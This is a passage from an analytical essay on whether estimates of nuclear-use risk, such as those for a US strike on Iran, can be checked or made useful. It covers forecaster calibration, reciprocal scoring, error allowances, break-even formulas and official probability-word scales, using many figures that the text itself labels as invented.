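The warning may even have prevented the situation it applied to, which would have made it impossible to check whether the forecast was right. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) reports that the United States, fearing a nuclear strike, made Ukraine let the Russians leave Kherson without pursuing them. This is weak evidence, because it is a news agency's summary of a Telegram post about Woodward's book.

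It takes several cases to discredit a high estimate, although a single case of nuclear use can come close to confirming one. Suppose Ukraine had surrounded the 30,000 troops, the United States had done nothing and Russia had still held back. The agencies gave that result a 50 percent chance, and a critic who put the risk at 1 percent would have given it 99 percent. The evidence would favour the critic by only 2 to 1. If Russia had used a nuclear weapon, the evidence would have favoured the agencies by 50 to 1.

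Even several cases would not be enough to check an estimate if governments react to every warning. Suppose certain crises carry a 50 percent risk of nuclear use unless someone intervenes, and intervention cuts the risk to 2 percent (invented figures). If governments always intervene, there is an 82 percent chance that ten such crises all end without nuclear use. A sceptic who believes the risk is 2 percent with or without intervention would expect the same. Medical researchers solve this problem by withholding a treatment from half the patients, but no government would agree to ignore half of its nuclear warnings.

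### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, written during the crisis, argues that there is "no way of adjudicating between subjective estimates" of this kind. That is nearly true if adjudicating means checking estimates against the outcome. But there are other ways to find fault with an estimate, and at least a little evidence supports some of them.

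The most direct check is to score forecasts of the early links in the chain, as the previous section did for Iran. In 2022, forecasters could have given dated probabilities that Ukraine would retake Kherson or that Russia would withdraw across the Dnipro, and known by the end of November how they had done. This tests part of the estimate. Confidence in the rest depends on whether people who do well on such questions can also judge events that are much rarer or further away.

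Forecasters can probably estimate the chances of moderately rare events. Kwong and colleagues cite evidence that skilled geopolitical forecasters give meaningfully different probabilities to events with true chances of 10 and 1 percent, though they doubt that subject experts are as well calibrated. This is encouraging for the early branches of an event tree, but the evidence doesn't cover chances low enough to settle the disagreement between estimates of 1 and 0.1 percent.

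A record on unrelated rare events, such as the failure of a particular bank, would extend the test to smaller probabilities. Someone making five forecasts a week would have 331 in about 15 months, rather than 3,300 years. A good result would show that the forecaster handles small probabilities well when there are base rates to start from. An author on Metaculus has run forecasting events for nuclear experts, with questions on North Korean nuclear tests and American withdrawal from NATO, and considers nuclear use fundamentally different from such questions.

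Estimates over long horizons are even harder to check. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose better ways to judge forecasts about catastrophes, but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. They note that feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A five-year estimate for Iran would fall just within that range, while the survey questions about 2045 are well beyond it.

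Some of superforecasters' apparent talent comes from hard work. In an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 17 superforecasters clearly beat ordinary participants, but they also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with about 40 for the ordinary participants. That effort should help when there is something relevant to look up, but nobody can look up how often presidents order a nuclear strike after conventional bombs have failed.

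### Checking forecasts against each other

Analysts can check a forecaster's estimates for contradictions, such as the conjunction fallacy, even when no event ever tests them. In October 2022, Samotsvety noted that a contract on Russia using a nuclear weapon offensively that year was trading at about 6 cents on Polymarket, which implies a chance of about 6 percent. Anyone who accepted both that price and the agencies' 50 percent chance of nuclear use after an encirclement had to put the chance of an encirclement before the new year at 12 percent or less, since half of anything higher would exceed 6 percent. Someone who put it at one in three had to reject either the market price or the agencies' estimate.

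Checks like this do catch mistakes. In the Carnegie workshops, they revealed that participants who stressed how unpredictable escalation was had given numbers that implied great confidence in a single path. But such a check can't show which of two consistent forecasters is right. A forecaster who gives 0.001 percent for nuclear use and 99.999 percent for no use passes, and so does one who gives 40 and 60 percent. The check also can't show which part of an inconsistent forecast to change. Kwong and colleagues decline to say whether the participants' confident numbers or their cautious words were closer to the truth.

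*Reciprocal scoring* describes a way to reward forecasters for accuracy when no outcome can be observed. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate panels and reward each person for predicting the other panel's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters can also match each other perfectly without effort, for example if three of them all answer "zero" without thinking. The method therefore needs a strong team culture or at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious.

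They tested it in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, the weather, and share and oil prices. Some could win a prize for matching the real outcome, and others for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery. The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

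| Group | What earned the prize | Median error of the best guess | Median error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | Matching the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses. It did slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin, when participants also had to say how uncertain they were.

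The result is encouraging for questions like those in the experiment, but it transfers poorly to nuclear use. Participants gave ranges for quantities such as a temperature, and the ranges went no further out than the 5 percent tails, so the experiment did not test small probabilities. The superforecasters whom the reciprocal group tried to match were also competing for a prize that depended on the real outcome, which tied both groups' forecasts to reality. Two panels forecasting nuclear use, by contrast, could be scored only against each other.

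They might then settle on conventional wisdom. Suppose an honest estimate would give weight $w$ to a forecaster's own research and $1-w$ to a figure that everyone knows, such as "about 1 percent". If the forecaster cares about the truth with strength $\alpha$ and about matching the others with strength $\pi$, and the others reason in the same way, the weight on research becomes

$$k=\frac{\alpha w}{\alpha+\pi(1-w)}.$$

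If $w=\tfrac12$, a forecaster who cares equally about truth and the prize gives research a third of the weight instead of the half it should get. A forecaster who cares only about the prize ignores the research and repeats the familiar number. Karger and colleagues avoid this in their model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared opinion, so that $w=1$ and $k=1$. That assumption looks doubtful for nuclear risk, where a few published figures circulate widely.

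Private information causes a related problem, because someone who has read an untranslated article should leave it out of their forecast if the other panel won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5 percent. But no team of outsiders would have found the Russian intercepts of 2022, so a panel member who had seen them would have earned more by ignoring them.

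Reciprocal scoring may still be worth trying as a way to encourage careful work on policy questions. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid deaths under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think held up well. Two panels could likewise predict each other's estimates of the nuclear risk with and without a strike on Iran. If they agreed, that would show that careful people read the public evidence alike, but they could all be wrong by the same factor of ten.

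### Arguments and archives

Disagreement between participants can be more useful than agreement if someone finds out what caused it. Kwong and colleagues showed participants their results and asked them to discuss why they differed. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected four crises to develop quite differently before any nuclear use and identically afterwards. Another expected three of the four to develop almost identically before nuclear use and to diverge only afterwards. Averaging their numbers would have hidden their disagreement about whether the original dispute still matters after a nuclear weapon has been used.

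The historical record can help with other disputes, though it can't settle that one. Participants also disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another 100 people had died. Their estimates implied, on average, a 40 to 45 percent chance that the alert would come first. States have put nuclear forces on alert many times, so historians could compare that figure with the record. If it turned out to be badly wrong, participants would have a reason to revise that link in their chains, but not the last one.

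More is known about past alerts now than at the time. In March 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days, and a writer with KGB connections later hinted at a nuclear strike. Perkovich cites the historian Michael Gerson's conclusion that no available evidence shows Moscow ever seriously considered one. The threats seem to have been meant to push China into negotiations. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state during the war, said in 1985 that the aim had been to warn the Soviets off and that "We were far from a decision to go to nuclear war." Perkovich says Kissinger was often duplicitous but thinks this account is closer to the truth.

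Evidence that emerges later can show that a crisis was more or less dangerous than it looked. The discovery that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes in 1962, for example, showed that the Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous than it had seemed. Similar evidence may emerge about 2022. A Russian order to prepare a weapon in case Ukraine surrounded the army at Kherson would make the 50 percent estimate look sensible or even low. Minutes in which Putin ruled out nuclear use would suggest that the real risk was much smaller, though the agencies' conclusion might still have been fair given what they had heard.

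The archives may not contain a record of what Putin would have done about a surrounded army, because he may never have decided. Perkovich points out that leaders may not be clear in their own minds about what they intend, particularly if their first plans fail. Historians could still learn from the archives whether the agencies' 50 percent estimate was about Kherson or Crimea, and so at least know what the forecast was.

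## Is such an uncertain number of any use to someone deciding on a strike?

A president deciding whether to strike Iran has to act before the archives open, using estimates of nuclear risk that differ by a factor of ten or more and that nobody can check. Critics think he would do better without a number, because it gives false precision and advisers can adjust it to suit the policy he already prefers. Defenders reply that he will act on some guess about the risk whether or not anyone writes it down.

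### Guesses in words and in numbers

James Mattis, a US general who later became Trump's defense secretary, wrote in 2008 that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, objects that if nobody can judge the likely results of a decision, nobody can say that one choice is more likely to succeed than another, and most debate about foreign policy is pointless. Anyone who supports a strike must believe that its chances of success are high enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected harms.

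*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the space shuttle Challenger and artificial intelligence. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large trials to draw on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is just one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

These replies refute the extreme version of the critics' argument, but they don't show that a president needs a precise figure. A president who orders a strike reveals only that he thinks the nuclear risk is below the level that would have stopped him. Friedman recognises a weaker and more plausible objection, that such judgments are useful only in broad terms. That objection seems right for nuclear use, because even the nearly one million geopolitical forecasts in Friedman's database aren't enough to show that anyone can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent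 risk.

The critics' best example comes from April 2011, when President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director said about 60. Teams told to argue the sceptical side gave estimates as low as 30 or 40 percent. Obama said that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". Someone could have asked how low the probability would have to be before the raid stopped being worthwhile. If that threshold had been 25 percent (an invented figure), every estimate would have supported the raid, and the advisers would not have needed to settle their disagreement.

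Vague words caused more trouble in 1961. An officer wrote that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance" and meant it as a warning, much as a C is a "fair" grade. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading it that way. The head of the Marine Corps, however, thought the plan should have worked, and supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers.

Officials can slant numbers too. Scouras complains in *Reflections* that analysis is "too often just another weapon in the arsenal to promote an agenda". In the earlier example, an official who wanted a strike could report a total risk of 0.21 percent, and an opponent 1.4 percent, by changing only the assumed chance that the president orders a nuclear attack. Nobody could prove either of them wrong, but anyone who saw both event trees could find the step they disagreed about, which is a good reason to publish the calculations.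 Without them, a number may mislead more than a word because, as the National Academies point out, people can find a precise estimate more trustworthy than a range.

### Which risks governments quantify

In their 2023 report, the National Academies concluded that a figure for the overall risk of nuclear war "may have little or no policy relevance", because direct evidence is so scarce and decision-makers may be unable to account for the uncertainty. They were more hopeful about narrower estimates, such as how reliable a country's nuclear stockpile is, how quickly a material in a weapon degrades, or how often a detector at a border crossing will miss radiation, since tests provide data on all of these. For a strike on Iran, the nearest equivalents might be the chance that a conventional bomb reaches a chamber at a given depth, or the share of Iranian missiles that Israel would intercept. Such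 figures improve the estimates for the early branches of an event tree, but analysts can't use them to estimate the probability that a president orders a nuclear attack.

The report also found that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful than estimating an absolute risk. Such a comparison should help planners choose between two versions of a strike, such as one that hits sites with Russian staff and one that avoids them, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to strike at all. Doubling the risk from 0.01 to 0.02 percent is very different from doubling it from 1 to 2 percent. The National Academies also acknowledge that calculating a relative risk generally requires an absolute one to start from.

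For the second-phase report, published in 2024, the committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking US agencies how they assess nuclear risks.

| Agency | What it assesses | How |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces | The risk that deterrence fails, for each nuclear-armed adversary | A qualitative assessment, refreshed daily |
| Department of Homeland Security | Terrorist attacks, including nuclear ones | Scenarios with modelled probabilities and consequences |
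| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | The effects of nuclear explosions | Computer models, mainly of immediate military effects |
| Intelligence agencies | What adversaries intend and can do | Structured analysis, mostly without US plans |

Few of the efforts identified by the National Academies committee dealt with the overall risk of nuclear war. The main one was at Strategic Command, whose commander summarises it every week for the defense secretary. Officials briefed the president on it directly at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis. The committee adds that other agencies either did not know about this work or dismissed it.

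None of these methods would give a president the probability that an American strike on Iran leads to nuclear use. Strategic Command's assessment covers threats from adversaries that have nuclear weapons, and Iran has none. It also leaves out minor conflicts and accidental launches. The intelligence agencies, for reasons of oversight, don't analyse how an adversary's behaviour interacts with American plans and choices. The added risk of a strike depends on that interaction, so someone in the White House or the Pentagon has to judge it.

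Scouras examines four ways of estimating the likelihood of nuclear use: historical cases, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment (which includes event trees) and the theory of complex systems. He concludes that none is enough alone and that analysts have to combine them, as a juror weighs different kinds of evidence. He recommends several independent studies, partly so that people stop repeating the result of a single one, as they did with Senator Lugar's survey. He thinks a comprehensive assessment might cost $10 million.

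Scouras also defends wide ranges. If a careful study finds that the risk could be high or low, it undermines the comfortable belief that the risk must be low. When analysts can't make a full estimate, he suggests a less ambitious goal, such as a lower bound. They can get one by adding up the risks from only the paths they know about, provided they haven't overestimated any of the steps. If even that minimum is too high to accept, the decision-maker doesn't need a full estimate.

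### When the estimate is tiny

An official might report that a strike carries a one in a million risk of nuclear use. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe *if the reasoning behind it is sound*. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

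With the allowance for error used earlier for long chains (a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and a 1 percent risk of nuclear use if it is), the overall risk is

$$0.000001\times 0.99+0.01\times 0.01\approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the official's figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 percent allowance for error is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals receive, and many flawed papers do not warrant retraction. Experts make large mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.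 An event tree that omits a path to nuclear use has the same kind of fault, but there is no equivalent test to reveal it.

Ord and colleagues argue that if an extremely low estimate is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because practically any other value is higher. The correction for possible error is much smaller for less extreme estimates. The worked example gave a risk of 0.32 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tree is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 percent, the estimate rises only to 0.39 percent.

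The argument's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult part to estimate. If that risk is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the official's estimate rises only from one in a million to two in a million. The argument is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate needs strong support than for producing a replacement.

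A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can provide some of that support. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But many estimates for Iran rely on the same few historical cases, so they could easily share a flaw.

The estimate of what happens without a strike can be wrong too. An analyst who allows for error only when estimating the risk of striking will bias the comparison against a strike.

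### How large would the added risk have to be?

Ord and colleagues also show how to test a decision without knowing the probability. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth and kill its 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the risk can be no higher than about 1.5 in 10 million. The decision then depends on whether anyone can justify a figure that low.

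A similar test works for a strike. Let $B$ be the number of lives that planners expect the strike to save on balance, leaving nuclear use aside. $B$ is negative if the strike would cost more lives than it saves. Let $L$ be the number of people that nuclear use would kill. Counting only lives, and counting them all equally, the strike is worthwhile as long as

$$\text{added risk}<\frac{B}{L}.$$

The table gives this break-even point for some invented losses.

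| Deaths from nuclear use | If the strike otherwise saves 1,000 lives | If the strike otherwise costs 5,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | It may add up to 5 points of risk | It must remove at least 25 points |
| 200,000 | It may add up to 0.5 points | It must remove at least 2.5 points |
| 2 million | It may add up to 0.05 points | It must remove at least 0.25 points |

If a strike would otherwise save 1,000 lives and nuclear use would kill 200,000, the strike breaks even when it adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear use. An adviser who thinks it adds 0.01 points and another who thinks it adds 0.3 differ by a factor of thirty, but both should support the strike. A third who thinks it adds 2 points should oppose it. A better estimate is worth seeking only if the plausible range includes the break-even point.

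A strike that causes a net loss of 5,000 lives, leaving nuclear use aside, can be worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of nuclear use enough to make up for them. If nuclear use would kill 200,000 people, the strike has to lower that risk by at least 2.5 percentage points. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the risk is at least 2.5 percent if the government holds back, not just that nuclear use is very unlikely to follow a strike.

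Ignoring the risk of nuclear use without a strike can reverse the answer. Suppose again that the strike otherwise saves 1,000 lives, that nuclear use would kill 200,000 people, and that the total risk after a strike is 0.8 percent. Someone who compared that total with the limit of 0.5 percent would reject the strike. But if not striking carries a risk of 0.5 percent, the strike adds only 0.3 percentage points and passes the test. It would fail if the risk of not striking were 0.1 percent, because it would then add 0.7 points.

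The formula assumes that nuclear use would kill equally many people with and without a strike, which is doubtful. An American nuclear attack on Pickaxe Mountain might kill 10,000 people, and an Iranian bomb on Tel Aviv 500,000 (these figures are also invented). A 1 percent risk of the first means 100 expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent risk of the second means 500. When the losses differ this much, analysts should compare the expected deaths from each path.

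The losses are also hard to estimate. Scouras notes that some nuclear wars would kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more. A death count also leaves out the damage to the nuclear taboo and the possibility that other countries would be encouraged to build nuclear weapons. People can skew this test by choosing an estimate of the losses that suits their case, but they have to state that estimate.

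### Do strikes delay a bomb or hasten it?

Supporters of striking Iran mostly expect to lower the risk of nuclear use by keeping Iran from getting a bomb. There is some evidence for this. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concludes that the strikes of June 2025 significantly set back Iran's programme and took away its option of building a bomb quickly. It also finds that the *threat* of force has sometimes worked. Iran halted its secret weapons programme in 2003 partly because continuing risked a military attack, and later hesitated to rush for a bomb because Israel and the United States might notice and intervene. But a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so these cases are only indirect evidence for bombing.

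The same study provides evidence that military pressure pushed Iran towards a bomb. In late 2024 or early 2025, after Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defences, Iran reportedly began exploring a quicker route to a crude nuclear device. US intelligence judged in January 2025 that pressure was building on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme. The attacks that June left Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium in tunnels too deep for American bombs. But US and Israeli intelligence had detected work relevant to a weapon around March 2024, before Israel's first strike on Iranian soil that year, so Iran was probably not responding only to being bombed.

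The evidence from older cases is mixed. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme, but it still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. Syria, as far as outsiders know, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Neither country had Iran's experience with enrichment, which bombs can't easily destroy.

Strikes may also influence countries other than the target. SIPRI judges that the June 2025 war showed how vulnerable non-nuclear states are to nuclear-armed ones, and helped normalize the "preventive" use of force. Other governments could conclude that they need a bomb, or that trying to get one would be dangerous.

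How much this dispute matters depends on what Iran would do with a bomb. Suppose that without a strike, Iran has a 10 percent chance of getting a bomb within five years, and that an Iranian bomb would carry a 2 percent chance of nuclear use. The risk by this route is 0.2 percent. A strike that halves Iran's chance of getting a bomb lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a strike that doubles it raises the risk by 0.2. Both changes are far smaller than the 2.5 points that would justify losing 5,000 lives in the earlier example. Someone who believes Trump's claim that Iran would use a bomb would replace the 2 percent with nearly 100 percent. Halving the chance of a bomb would then lower the risk by about 5 points. With these invented figures, the decision depends more on what Iran would do with a bomb than on whether strikes delay one.

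### Writing the estimate down

The National Academies say a description of a risk should answer four questions: what can happen, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. Someone deciding on a strike also needs to know the risk without a strike, the main paths to nuclear use, why experts disagree, and what news would change the estimate. In the example below, the risk with a strike comes from the earlier event tree, and all the figures are invented.

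| Part of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Anyone in the war on Iran detonates a nuclear weapon against an adversary |
| Period | Five years from the decision on whether to resume large-scale bombing |
| Consequences | From 10,000 deaths at a remote site to 500,000 in a city |
| Risk with the strike | About 0.3 percent, or 3 in 1,000 (range 0.03 to 3 percent) |
| Risk without the strike | About 0.2 percent, or 2 in 1,000 (range 0.02 to 2 percent) |
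| Added risk | About 0.1 points (range 0.01 to 1 point) |
| Main paths | An Iranian bomb, an American attack on a buried site, missiles that endanger Israel |
| Main disagreement | Whether the president would order a nuclear attack if conventional bombs failed |
| What would raise it | Signs that Iran is moving its enriched uranium, or that the president has asked for nuclear options |
| What would lower it | The return of inspectors, or a lasting ceasefire |

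Subtracting the high end of one range from the low end of the other, and vice versa, would suggest that the strike could lower the risk by as much as 2 points or raise it by as much as 3. That is misleading if the same doubts affect both estimates. For instance, an analyst who thinks the president is more willing to use nuclear weapons should raise the estimated risk both with and without a strike. The example assumes that the two estimates rise and fall together, so it subtracts low from low and high from high. In practice, analysts should calculate the difference separately for each set of assumptions.

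Giving both a percentage and a frequency also helps, because people tend to find "1 in 100" more alarming than "1 percent", as the National Academies note.

Words are harder to interpret than an uncertain number. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief of estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words, but some analysts resisted. According to Heard's (2019) review of *War and Chance*, Kent called these analysts "poets" because they thought conveying uncertainty took the full resources of the English language.

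Official scales now give numerical meanings to words for probability, but they differ. The table compares the scales used by US intelligence agencies, British intelligence (the "probability yardstick") and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

| Probability | US intelligence | British intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
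| 0.5% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | Remote, or almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |

A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale of probability terms and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which could easily cause confusion when the two governments discuss a joint operation. Still, either scale is good enough for judging the early steps of a conflict, such as whether Iran will hit back at an American base.

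The scales are too coarse for nuclear use. The American one starts at 1 percent, and on the British one everything up to about 5 percent is a "remote chance". A minister who hears that a strike adds a "remote chance" of nuclear use can't tell whether the adviser means 0.01 percent or 4 percent. If the break-even point is 0.5 percentage points, the first figure would support the strike and the second would rule it out. The adviser should give at least an order of magnitude along with the word.
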